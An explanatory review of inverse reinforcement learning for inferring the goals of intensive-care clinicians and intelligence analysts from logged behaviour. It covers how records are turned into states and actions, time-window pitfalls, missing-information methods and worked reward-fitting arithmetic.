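# Inferring the goals of clinicians and analysts from their behaviour to support their decisions

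## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour, and why a decision aid needs it

Goal inference means estimating what a person is trying to achieve from a record of what they did. It is useful in decision aids, which are software that informs or advises a person who makes the final decision, such as a doctor setting a drug dose or an intelligence analyst working through reports. These decision-makers rarely write down their goals, but hospital and office systems log their actions. Researchers in machine learning, economics and human–computer interaction have developed several ways of inferring the goal from these actions. The best known is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which estimates a numerical score that would explain the recorded choices.

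### One action, several goals

An intensive-care consultant is treating a patient with septic shock, a severe infection in which blood pressure falls dangerously low. The patient has had high blood pressure for years. Mean arterial pressure, the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, is 66 mmHg, just above the 65 that guidelines recommend as a minimum. The consultant nonetheless raises the dose of noradrenaline, a drug that narrows the blood vessels, until the pressure reaches 72. She may want to protect the kidneys, or she may be worried about blood flow to the heart muscle or the brain. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026) heard all of these concerns when they interviewed 18 consultants in Edinburgh for *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*. Sixteen agreed that patients with chronic high blood pressure might need a higher target, and thirteen would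 consider kidney function. One doubted that a higher pressure would do much for an injured kidney and named the brain and the heart as the organs to base the target on.

The right advice depends on which concern she has. If it is the kidneys, she needs to see urine output over the next few hours, and a sensible aid would suggest lowering the dose again if the output does not improve. If it is the brain, the patient's mental state is the better guide. She cannot settle the choice from the clinical evidence alone. A systematic review, *Impact of Elevated Blood Pressure Targets on Splanchnic Ischemia and Mortality* (2026), found no meaningful survival benefit, and possibly some harm, from routinely aiming for a higher blood pressure in septic shock, but noted that patients with chronic hypertension may gain some kidney protection. An aid designed only to improve survival would therefore advise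 her to lower the dose, while one designed to protect the kidneys might leave it unchanged.

An analyst who types the name of a senior cleric into a search tool, opens three articles and saves a paragraph could be writing a profile of the man, mapping divisions among the clergy, or trying to find out who decides on the country's nuclear programme. *Capturing User Intent for Analytic Process* (Santos, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) used logs from eight analysts in an exercise of this kind. One analyst started with a question about a nuclear weapons programme and another with a question about a religious leader, though both had the same assignment, on the clergy's position and the president's nuclear policy. Software that relied only on search terms would tend to send the second analyst biographies.

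### States, actions and rewards

Most work on inferring goals from sequences of decisions uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software learns to choose actions that earn a high score. For example, OVISS (Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025) used records of more than 14,000 patients to work out when doctors should start vasopressin, an additional drug for raising blood pressure, in septic shock. *ABC’S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) examines the study's design for clinicians.

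The *state* is the patient's situation at one moment, which OVISS represents with 14 variables. The *action* is what the doctor does in that state, either starting vasopressin or waiting. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over time. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the doctors on a ward start vasopressin in three out of ten patients with a certain set of readings, their policy gives that action a probability of 0.3 in that state. The *reward function* assigns numerical scores to states and actions to represent what the decision-maker is trying to achieve. In OVISS, a death scores −20 and a reduction in the noradrenaline dose scores +1.

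Two more ingredients complete what mathematicians call a *Markov decision process*: the probabilities with which each state and action lead to the next state, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the total that a decision-maker can expect from following a policy as

V(s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + β·r(s₁, a₁) + β²·r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

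where r is the reward, s and a are the state and action at each step, E is the average over everything that might happen, and β is the discount factor. OVISS sets β at 0.99, so a reward one step later counts for 99% as much. The best policy makes this total as large as possible. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the patient got there. Murray and colleagues warn that this leaves out things doctors use, such as recent trends and whether the patient received the right antibiotics in time.

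The reward numbers contain trade-offs that are easy to overlook. If we ignore discounting, twenty reductions in the noradrenaline dose offset the penalty for one death, and Murray and colleagues worry that small repeated rewards can come to outweigh that penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management* (2026), which concerns low blood pressure during surgery, gives its software +15 if the patient escapes kidney injury for three days and −15 otherwise, and subtracts 1.75 for each state in which the pressure is too low. The difference between the two kidney outcomes is therefore worth about 17 such states. *A reinforcement learning algorithm to optimize resource utilization in combat casualty care* (2025) aims to bring heart rate and blood pressure into a healthy range with the least fluid, which is scarce on a battlefield. The designers of all these systems wrote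 the goal themselves, so a clinician with other priorities would get advice that serves the designers' goal instead of their own.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

OVISS is an instance of the forward problem, in which the reward function is known and the task is to compute the behaviour that maximises reward. The inverse problem is to work out what reward function could have produced a given behaviour.

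A small invented example shows how choices carry this information. Suppose the consultant weighs only the benefit to the kidneys and the strain on the heart when she considers a higher dose, and the weight she gives each is unknown. For one patient she expects two units of kidney benefit and one unit of strain, and she raises the dose. A unit of strain must therefore count for less than two units of benefit. For another patient she expects one unit of each, and she leaves the dose alone, so a unit of strain must count for more than a unit of benefit. Together, these decisions put the ratio of the strain weight to the benefit weight between one and two, and further decisions would narrow that range. In realistic problems each action also changes what the doctor can do later, so an algorithm has to propose weights, work out the policy they imply, compare it with the records and adjust the weights.

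The example depends on a *choice model*, an assumed link between the reward function and behaviour. Here, the model assumes that the consultant never makes a mistake. A very common alternative is *Boltzmann rationality*, which allows mistakes but treats better actions as exponentially more likely. Even with the right choice model, many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. In the extreme case, if the reward is zero everywhere, any behaviour is optimal.

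### Copying, estimating, recognising and asking

People often run IRL together with three other ways of learning from a decision-maker, and a decision aid gets something different from each.

The simplest way to learn from behaviour is to copy it, which researchers call imitation learning. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) applies this method to chronic and acute illness, with rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis as examples, and estimates from past records how likely each treatment is in each patient state under current practice. An aid built this way can show a junior doctor what colleagues usually do with such a patient, but not why they do it. It is also of little help when the hospital adopts a drug that does not appear in the records.

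Estimating a reward function is meant to fill that gap. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the reward function as a succinct statement of preferences that remains useful when circumstances differ mildly from those in the data. Rawat and Rust give an example from economics. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past purchases alone give little basis for predicting the effect of a tax cut. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated what car owners want, and used that to compute how they would behave under tax rates Denmark had never tried. In the same way, an estimate of a clinician's priorities could be applied to a new drug, provided that it captures her actual priorities and not merely something that happens to fit the data. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that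 a reward function that misstates an expert's intentions is acceptable if it helps someone imitate the expert, but not if the aim is to understand the expert. To advise a doctor in light of her own goals, a decision aid needs a reward function that represents those goals correctly.

Goal recognition is a narrower task, which Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, define as choosing, from a fixed list of candidate goals, the one that best explains some of the actions a person has taken. One established method counts landmarks, which are actions that every route to a goal must include. If a goal has ten landmarks and the log contains six of them, the goal scores 0.6, and the method selects the highest-scoring goal or goals. On four benchmark planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages, its selection included the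 true goal 45% of the time when only a tenth of the actions were visible and 99% of the time when all of them were. GPT-5.4, OpenAI's frontier model at the time of the tests, scored 47% and 79%, but it named between four and five goals on average to reach the 47%. Goal recognition suits an aid that has to react after a few clicks. However, the benchmark's candidates always include the true goal, and no one can guarantee that a list of a consultant's possible reasons will include the real one.

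Interviewing people about their goals also costs little and can reveal goals that nobody thought to list, but what people say may not match what they do. Every consultant MacKay and colleagues interviewed described situations in which they would adjust the pressure target to the patient's diagnosis. Yet in the unit's records, 53 of 66 patients had the standard target of 65 on admission, and targets were similar whatever the patient's age, diagnosis or other illnesses. These findings only suggest a mismatch, because some patient groups were tiny (eight people had ischaemic heart disease) and the study did not link particular consultants to particular patients.

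### What an inferred goal is for

One use of inferred goals is to audit past practice. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) argue in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that improving a decision process first requires a transparent description of how people decide now, including how aggressively a given clinician treats. Some audits also label individual decisions as poor. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) work that does this by comparing each clinician's behaviour with the consensus of colleagues.

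That step needs care, as an example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) shows. Doctors give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure, who make up a quarter of the total, and treatment B to everyone else. The dataset lacks blood pressure. Under standard IRL, B will then appear to be the better treatment and a quarter of the decisions will look like mistakes, although every one was correct. An auditor cannot tell from the data which account is true, and so has to decide whether to trust the records or the doctors. In a related case, *Learning from Disagreement* treats an *override*, a clinician's rejection or change of a recommendation, as a lesson for the software rather than an error by the clinician.

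An inferred reward function can also replace the hand-written one in a treatment recommender. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed inferring the reward function for tasks such as driving, where people can demonstrate what they want far more easily than they can specify the trade-offs. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, Barnes and colleagues estimated travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Medicine is a harder case. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that classical IRL assumes the observed behaviour is close to optimal, an assumption that clinical practice often violates because expertise, local protocols and patients vary. If the doctors in the data habitually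 start a drug too late, a recommender trained on their inferred goals may learn to favour the delay.

For an analyst, the main benefit is better-selected information. Santos and colleagues define *intent* as a set of goals, the analyst's commitment to each, and the actions the analyst takes towards them. This definition covers more than topics of interest, which matters because two people interested in the same cleric can need quite different documents about him.

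Their larger aim was to group analysts who share a goal but pursue it differently, and the same comparison can reveal disagreement within a team. The Edinburgh consultants, for example, disagreed about patient age. Half gave it no weight. Of the rest, some would accept a lower pressure in septic patients over 65, and others would aim for a higher one in older people. Because most patients get the standard target anyway, two consultants who disagree could share a ward for weeks and notice only when one hands over an elderly patient to the other. An aid with an estimate of each consultant's priorities could in principle alert them to the difference before then.

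### Where the idea comes from

Economists have long inferred what people want from what they choose, and call the result a *revealed preference*. Rawat and Rust trace the statistical side of this work to Daniel McFadden's 1973 models of choice and Rust's 1987 extension to sequences of choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell stated the problem for machine learning in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to obtain a reward function for building capable artificial agents. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes their reason for preferring a reward function to a copied policy: it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". The two fields developed separately, but Rawat and Rust show that a leading form of inverse reinforcement learning and the economists' standard model are mathematically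 nearly the same.

Research on user modelling, which tries to work out what a computer user needs, began with the design of helpful software. By 1988 researchers were modelling the goals of airline pilots to decide what to display in the cockpit. Microsoft began its Lumière project in 1993, and a descendant shipped as the Office Assistant in Office 97. In *The Lumière Project*, Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998) distinguish a user's goals (the tasks the user is focusing on) from the user's needs (the information or automated help that would make those tasks quicker or easier).

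Before building anything, they tested whether human experts could infer people's goals from their behaviour. The experts sat in another room, watched people work in Excel and typed advice to them, without knowing what tasks the people had been set. They could often identify the goal, but they were usually unsure of it, and their wrong guesses misled users. Users took the advice seriously even though they knew the help system was experimental, and when the advice was wrong they often tried out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and misled the users further. With practice the experts gave less advice and began to phrase it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x, then..."

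## Turning clinical and analytic records into a decision problem

Before an algorithm can infer a goal, a researcher has to turn the record into states, actions and time steps. Hospitals keep records for monitoring, ordering and billing, and these seldom show where a decision began or who really made it. A poor choice of states, actions or time steps can lead the algorithm to infer a goal the decision-maker never had. Researchers have measured the effects of such choices mainly in treatment recommenders with hand-written reward functions. IRL starts from the same prepared records, so the same choices can distort the goals it infers.

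### Whose decisions count

Many of the medical studies use MIMIC, a public database that includes intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. MIMIC's caregiver table lists an identifier for each staff member, but the identifier on an entry belongs to the person who documented it. For example, a nurse who charts a new noradrenaline rate may be carrying out a consultant's instruction.

The signature on an order may also fail to identify who made the decision. In *Residents or Consultants*, residents (doctors still in training) placed 96.8% of 6,471 orders for patients of an internal medicine service. Suppose two consultants supervise the same residents, and one gives fluids generously and the other sparingly. An analysis that groups orders by resident will find several doctors with moderate views on fluids, although neither consultant holds such a view.

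Local working practice can be a better guide to who made a decision. *Developing Resident-Sensitive Quality Measures for Internal Medicine* credits admissions and selected orders between 6 pm and 8 am at five Toronto hospitals to the senior resident on call, because that resident directs most decisions overnight and first discusses them with a senior physician the next morning. *Resident Exposure to Acutely Ill Patients Over the Course of Residency* credits drugs to the clinician who ordered them, procedures to the clinician who performed them, and anything else to the resident who first signed the main emergency department note, so one patient can count towards several residents. A reward function fitted to such a patient's whole stay would describe the unit's practice rather than any one doctor's priorities.

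### What the state contains

The state should contain what the decision-maker knew when she acted, including what she had already done. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained a recommender on 7,956 sepsis patients, both with and without each patient's earlier doses in the state. Without those doses, the software recommended a vasopressor at every time point, which the researchers call obviously harmful. They attribute this to doctors holding back once a patient has had a lot of treatment, and to such patients tending to do worse. If the state omits past doses, further treatment looks more beneficial than it is because the patients who go without it are sicker. Three earlier sepsis studies had left out treatment history.

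The same omission could distort an inferred goal. A doctor might withhold fluid from a patient with low blood pressure because the patient has already had four litres and has lungs that are filling with fluid. If the state includes the blood pressure but not the fluid already given, the doctor appears not to mind low blood pressure.

Researchers often compress the patient's history with a neural network, but nobody can justify the choice of network on clinical grounds. When Lu and colleagues replaced one common type of network with another that usually performs about as well, the software recommended fluids significantly more often. Compression also makes a reward function harder to interpret, since a clinician cannot learn much about her priorities from a weight on the 57th of 128 learned numbers.

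Clinical notes may give reasons for treatment decisions that monitors don't record, such as a family's wish to limit treatment. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) adds notes to the state and separates new text from text that repeats earlier notes. The timing of a note also matters, because one that a doctor writes after changing the dose may describe the decision the model is supposed to explain.

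### How events become actions

Doses vary continuously, but most of these models need a short list of actions. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) divides fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, giving 25 combinations. One vasopressor level runs from 0.08 to 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute. If a consultant raised the dose from 0.10 to 0.18 to protect the kidneys, it would therefore appear as no change, while a rise from 0.19 to 0.21 would appear as a new decision. Benac and colleagues use only four actions for low blood pressure in intensive care: no treatment, a vasopressor, a fluid bolus (a rapid infusion), or both. Their data could show that a doctor prefers vasopressors to fluids, but not that she prefers small doses.

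Some entries in the record are not decisions. In data from one of MIMIC's source systems, a running infusion has hourly entries whether or not anyone has reconsidered it, and replacing an empty bag sometimes appears as a new order. Software that treats every entry as a choice would count the bag change as a new prescription. The source system also stored noradrenaline and the saline that carries it as separate components, according to *The inputevents table* in MIMIC's documentation. A script that adds up all the saline would therefore include fluid that the doctor never chose as a treatment.

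### How long a time step is

Clinicians act at irregular times, but most researchers divide the record into equal time windows. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had resampled their data this way. Four hours is the usual window in sepsis research, largely because an influential 2018 study used it.

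Grouping records into time windows can mix up cause and effect. If the state includes a blood pressure reading from after the dose, the doctor seems to have treated a patient whose pressure was already normal. The usual remedy is to take the state from the previous window, but this can leave out the reading that prompted the treatment. Suppose a nurse measures a high blood glucose at 10:20 and raises the insulin at 10:34. With hourly windows, the insulin increase is then paired with the normal reading from before 10:00, and the high reading appears to result from the increase. A reward function fitted to many such pairs could favour high glucose.

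Frost and colleagues counted these reversals among 12,238 MIMIC patients on continuous insulin, looking for high glucose readings followed by an insulin increase and low readings followed by a reduction. Time windows reversed the order of reading and response in more than 70% of these pairs, and wider windows reversed more. The reversals are unsurprising because staff typically responded to a high reading within 14 minutes and to a low one within 8.

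Lu and colleagues avoid both errors by closing the window at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements into the next one. Another solution is to keep the natural intervals and use a *semi-Markov* model, in which the time between decisions can vary. In an ordinary model with discount factor β, the value of an action is the immediate reward r plus β·V(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next state. If Δt units of time pass before the next decision, the semi-Markov version is

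r + β^Δt · V(s′)

where r now adds up the discounted rewards during the interval. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, found that only algorithms of this kind learned the best policy in simulated tasks with variable timing. They obtained similar results with records of warfarin dosing for stroke prevention.

The practical effect of window length is harder to establish. Sun and Tang compared windows of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays. One- and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable policies overall, but only under one of their two training methods. They had to judge the policies from past records, which they had also cut into windows. Frost and colleagues could check the accuracy of such retrospective estimates because they used a simulator of 30 patients with type 1 diabetes. Every policy trained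 on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician who had generated the data, yet the retrospective estimates for policies trained on windowed data were 1.5 to 3 times too high. The simulator drew the gaps between decisions at random, whereas a real clinician comes back sooner when she is worried. The gaps in a hospital record may therefore reflect her priorities, and cutting the record into equal windows erases that information.

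### Which options were available

A choice reveals a preference only among the options the person had. For example, when the United States ran short of noradrenaline in 2011, the share of patients with septic shock who received it at 26 affected hospitals fell from 77% to 56%, while use of phenylephrine, another vasopressor, rose from 36% to 54%. If a model omitted the shortage, its results would suggest that doctors' preference for noradrenaline had weakened.

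Ignoring which drugs were in stock can reverse the preference a model infers. Suppose doctors choose drug A over drug B nine times out of ten when the pharmacy has both, but A is out of stock half the time. Across the whole record they choose A in only 45% of cases. Under Boltzmann rationality, with a single decision and the usual scaling, the difference in reward between two options is the logarithm of the ratio in which people choose them. The true difference is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.2 in favour of A, but the pooled record gives ln(0.45/0.55), or about 0.2 in favour of B. A researcher can correct this by having the model compare only the drugs in stock at each decision, but stock levels and free beds may not be in the patient's record and may have to be obtained separately.

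In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) first tried an IRL method that compared doctors' behaviour with candidate policies on features tied to length of stay and the number of times a patient went on or off the ventilator. The method did not converge. They blamed this partly on the features, which also depend on how short of space the wards are. If a patient stays in intensive care because no ward bed is free, we can't infer what the doctor wanted from the length of the stay.

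Some recommenders instead exclude any treatment that doctors rarely gave to patients in a similar state. Sun and Tang do this to keep their software from recommending treatments with no track record. This is sensible for a recommender but does not help to infer goals, since doctors may rarely give a treatment because they cannot get it or because they think it is a bad idea.

### Which outcomes enter the reward

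In much applied IRL, the researcher lists the things the decision-maker might care about and the algorithm estimates their weights. Yu and colleagues built their list from one hospital's guidelines for taking patients off a ventilator. It includes stable vital signs, successful removal of the breathing tube and time spent on the ventilator, with seven weights in all. A doctor might leave the tube in overnight because the staff who could replace it in an emergency arrive at eight. Staffing is not on the list, so the algorithm can account for the delay only by adjusting the weights of things that are. It may therefore estimate that she gives little weight to time on the ventilator.

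The choice of patients can also hide a goal. Yu and colleagues excluded patients who were not successfully discharged, on the grounds that deaths in intensive care often have causes unrelated to ventilation or sedation. That is reasonable for their question, but if every patient in the data survives, we cannot infer how much doctors would give up for a better chance of survival. The exclusion also removes patients near death, for whom doctors may have put comfort first.

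Even when researchers write the reward function by hand, they disagree on which outcomes to use. According to *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning in treatment planning, some studies reward only survival at 90 days, and others combine clinical risk scores with differing weights. Lu and colleagues found that their software recommended high fluid doses more often with rewards based on a patient's condition at the end of the stay and on long-term survival than with a reward based on the next hour's prognosis. At one setting, it recommended the maximum fluid dose 40% of the time.

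### Hospital records and activity logs

An analyst's software can log each search, opened document and saved passage with a user account and a time. This makes it easier to tell who acted and when than in a hospital, where the person typing may be following someone else's plan. It is harder to tell what counts as an action. The analyst who looked up a cleric left five events in the log, but she may have made only one decision, to find out who advises him. Counting each click separately would also exaggerate some interests. An analyst who opens twenty articles because their headlines are vague would seem more interested in the subject than a colleague who finds the answer in the first one.

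The state is also harder to reconstruct for analysts than for clinicians. In intensive care, monitors and laboratories keep measuring the patient even when the doctor does nothing, but nothing measures how far an investigation has progressed. A log can show which documents an analyst has opened, but not what she already knew or what a colleague told her. A forty-minute gap in the log could mean careful reading or a meeting. She may never open a relevant report because she lacks clearance for it, which would look like lack of interest in the log. Outcomes are also scarcer, since a hospital knows within weeks whether most patients survived, while an analyst's judgement may not be confirmed for years, if ever.

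There is little public evidence on analysts, because their work is secret. *A Study of Information Gathering and Result Processing in Intelligence Analysis* observed three people on two tasks, one at the start of an investigation and one in the middle, when an analyst may already have plenty of evidence and a working model of the target. The same search could serve different purposes, perhaps to get an overview early on and to check a detail later, so it makes sense to include the stage of the work in the state. Three people are too few to show how much difference the stage makes.

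### When the record omits what the doctor saw

Even when all these choices are made well, the doctor may have seen something that nobody recorded. In an example from Benac and colleagues, doctors give treatment A instead of B when blood pressure is low, but the dataset omits blood pressure. All the patients then look identical, so any policy based on the data has to treat them identically. If we assume perfect choices, the quarter of decisions in favour of A therefore count as mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality, the same decisions instead imply that every doctor mildly prefers B for every patient, by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. More data would not help, because the same recorded state would keep leading to different actions.

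Benac and colleagues assume the opposite, that the doctors chose well, and ask how much missing information it would take to make that true. Their method, *minimum-perturbation IRL*, first fits one reward function to all patients using only the recorded variables. The fit uses a form of maximum-entropy IRL, a standard technique that allows for noisy choices. In the example, this step produces the mild preference for B.

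The method then freezes that reward function and gives each patient a set of adjustments, which raise or lower the reward for particular actions in particular regions of the recorded state. For patient n, the reward for action a in recorded state x becomes

r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙₖₐ

where r is the shared reward and the numbers z are the patient's adjustments. Each μₖ is a reference point among the recorded states, and κ is a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the reference point and fades towards zero further away. An adjustment therefore has most effect when the patient's recorded state is close to its reference point. A patient with low blood pressure needs an adjustment of more than 1.1 in favour of A before A becomes the better choice. The others already have B as the better choice and need little or no adjustment.

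Finally, the algorithm looks for adjustments that explain the actions but have a small total size. One penalty pushes unnecessary adjustments towards zero. Another keeps the policy without adjustments close to the one from the first step, so that any improvement has to come from the adjustments. The reward is frozen for the same reason, since the algorithm could otherwise change the shared goal instead of measuring what that goal failed to explain. The average size of the adjustments estimates how much information is missing.

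The researchers tested the method on three kinds of data. In the navigation tasks, a simulated expert moves across a square and turns left or right based on information hidden from the algorithm. In the cancer task, a simulated doctor decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. The hospital data cover 1,684 MIMIC stays of patients with low blood pressure, with a decision every hour. Accuracy is the percentage of actions that the model matches. For navigation, it is measured only in places where the hidden information matters.

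| Task | What the algorithm could see | Accuracy of ordinary IRL | Accuracy with adjustments | Average size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one turn | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two linked turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two independent turns | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tumour measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
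| Cancer | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weakly predictive variables | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation results are the most convincing because the researchers knew what they had hidden. The adjustments were about as large when one hidden fact governed both turns as they were for a single turn, but more than doubled when each turn had its own hidden fact. In the cancer simulator, the adjustments grew as the researchers hid more variables, and were largest around the months where ordinary IRL made most of its errors. In the intensive-care data, adding weakly predictive variables to time alone barely changed the size of the adjustments, while adding all the recorded variables cut it by more than half. The size of the adjustments therefore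 seems to depend on information that matters for decisions rather than on the number of variables in the dataset.

The 90% accuracy in intensive care is weaker evidence than it looks. With 30 reference points and four actions, each patient has up to 120 adjustments, while the average stay contains about 60 hourly decisions. The algorithm fits the adjustments to the same decisions on which accuracy is measured. The penalties constrain the adjustments, but accuracy would probably improve somewhat even if the doctors had acted only on the recorded data. Benac and colleagues also ran each experiment on a single set of trajectories and reported no error bars.

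The assumption of expertise matters even more. If the doctors in the blood pressure example had picked A for a random quarter of their patients, the dataset and the adjustments would be the same. Similarly, if one consultant favours fluids and another vasopressors, the method would treat their disagreement as missing information about their patients. The size of the adjustments therefore indicates how much information must be missing if the doctors were right, but it cannot show whether they were right.

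Small adjustments do not guarantee a correct goal either. Suppose the dataset omits blood pressure but includes a lactate reading that is high whenever blood pressure is low. Ordinary IRL could then explain every decision through lactate, with adjustments close to zero. The inferred goal would be to treat high lactate, although the doctors were treating low blood pressure. A decision aid built on that goal would give the wrong advice for patients whose lactate was high for another reason.

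## Fitting a reward function to observed choices

Once the records consist of states, actions and time steps, a researcher can look for the reward function that best explains the actions under the assumed choice model. A single decision with two options shows the arithmetic.

### One decision about one dose

Suppose doctors are deciding whether to give one unit of a vasopressor to patients whose blood pressure is below target. The dose raises the chance of reaching the target within the hour by 0.5 in one group of patients and by 0.2 in another. According to the records, doctors treat 73% of the first group and 40% of the second. A researcher assumes that the doctors care about two things, reaching the target and sparing the patient the drug, and wants to know how much weight they give to each.

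With two options, Boltzmann rationality becomes the logistic model that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes. Let B be the weight on reaching the target, D the weight on a dose unit, and g the gain in the chance of reaching the target. If withholding the drug has a reward of zero, giving it has a reward of B·g − D. The model sets this equal to the log-odds of treatment, where p is the share of patients treated:

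ln(p / (1 − p)) = B·g − D

The log-odds are ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, for the first group and ln(0.40/0.60), or about −0.4, for the second. This gives two equations:

0.5·B − D = 0.99

0.2·B − D = −0.41

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.3·B = 1.40, so B is about 4.67 and D about 1.34. Dividing D by B gives about 0.29, which is the gain in the chance of reaching the target at which a dose is just worth giving. Doctors with these weights would treat half of the patients with that gain and more than half of those with a larger gain.

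Two weights can always reproduce two percentages, so the perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right. A third group of patients would test it. The model predicts that doctors treat 57% of patients with a gain of 0.35. If they treated 80%, no pair of weights could reproduce all three figures, and the researcher would have to settle for the closest fit or look for something missing from the reward function.

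### Why only the ratio has meaning

The number 4.67 means little by itself. At a second hospital, doctors treat 88% of the first group and 31% of the second. The same calculation gives weights of about 9.3 and 2.7, both twice as large as before. Their ratio is unchanged, so a dose is still worth a gain of 0.29. The second hospital's doctors make the same trade-off as the first's, but more consistently. The larger weight on blood pressure doesn't show that they care twice as much about it, because the weight on avoiding the drug doubled too.

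The full logistic formula divides the reward by a *temperature* τ, which measures how noisy the choices are:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (B·g − D) / τ

Doubling both weights and the temperature τ leaves every prediction unchanged, so we cannot separate the size of the weights from the amount of noise using behaviour alone. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) follows the usual convention of setting τ to 1 and expressing rewards in the resulting units. Benac and colleagues set τ to 0.3 and keep it fixed when comparing the sizes of their adjustments, since changing it would change all the sizes. The zero point of the reward is also arbitrary, because adding ten to the reward of both options does not affect the difference between them.

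An aid that compares two consultants should therefore compare the ratios between each consultant's weights, because raw weights could make a consultant who chooses consistently look like one with strong views about blood pressure.

### When one decision affects the next

Suppose the poor responders are also receiving fluids, so that a dose given in an hour will raise their chance by 0.5, instead of 0.2 if given now. Each patient can have only one dose. A doctor with the same weights now has a good reason to wait, and the model below predicts that she will treat 15% of these patients immediately instead of 40%. A researcher who analysed each hour separately would mistake her waiting for a dislike of the drug, and conclude that she considers avoiding a dose to be worth as much as a gain of 0.39 in the patient's chance.

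To avoid this error, the model has to include the value of what comes later. The most widely used version does so with the *soft Bellman equations*:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β·E[V(s′)]

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Q is the value of taking action a in state s, which is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state s′. V is the value of being in a state before choosing an action, and π is the policy.

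In the example, the later decision has two options, worth 0 and 0.99, so V is ln(e⁰ + e^0.99), or about 1.31. With no discounting, waiting is worth 1.31 and treating now is worth −0.41. The difference, 1.72, is the log-odds of waiting, which gives the 15% probability of treating now.

V is higher than 0.99, the value of the better option. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the model treats people as maximising their reward plus a bonus for *entropy*, or randomness in their choices. A state with several reasonable options therefore has extra value. According to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, V can exceed the best option's value by at most the logarithm of the number of options. With the 25 dose combinations common in sepsis research, the difference could be as much as 3.2 at each decision, which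 is substantial when reaching the target blood pressure is worth only 4.67.

The usual form of Boltzmann rationality has no such bonus. It assigns the later decision a value of 0.99 and predicts that the doctor will treat 20% of the patients immediately. The two noisy models are identical for a single decision but make different predictions when one decision affects another. Skalse and Abate analyse the consequences of three models, these two and perfect optimality.

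### Matching whole trajectories

In most IRL work, the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, the quantities the decision-maker might care about. Here the features are the gain in the chance of reaching the target and the number of doses, with weights of B and −D. Abbeel and Ng showed that software can earn the same average reward as an expert without knowing the true weights, as long as its policy matches the expert's average feature totals.

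This is little help to someone who wants the weights themselves, because many sets of weights can lead to matching totals. An early solution was to choose the weights under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by the widest margin. Rawat and Rust report the objection of Ziebart and colleagues that real behaviour is noisy and sometimes mistaken, and that the features always miss something the expert cared about. Ziebart and colleagues proposed instead to choose, among all policies with matching totals, the one with the most randomness, since it assumes the least beyond what the data require. This policy turns out to satisfy the soft Bellman equations, and the method is known as *maximum causal entropy IRL*. Gleave and Toyer set out the procedure, which runs as follows:

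1. Add up the features along each recorded trajectory, discounting later steps, and average the totals over all patients.
2. Guess a set of weights.
3. Work backwards from the last time step with the soft Bellman equations to find the policy that these weights imply (the backward pass).
4. Apply this policy from the patients' starting states, using the transition probabilities, and compute the average feature totals it would produce (the forward pass).
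5. Subtract these totals from the recorded ones and move each weight a small step in the direction of the difference.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the two sets of totals agree.

In symbols, with θ for the weights and α for the step size, step 5 is

θ ← θ + α · (recorded totals − predicted totals)

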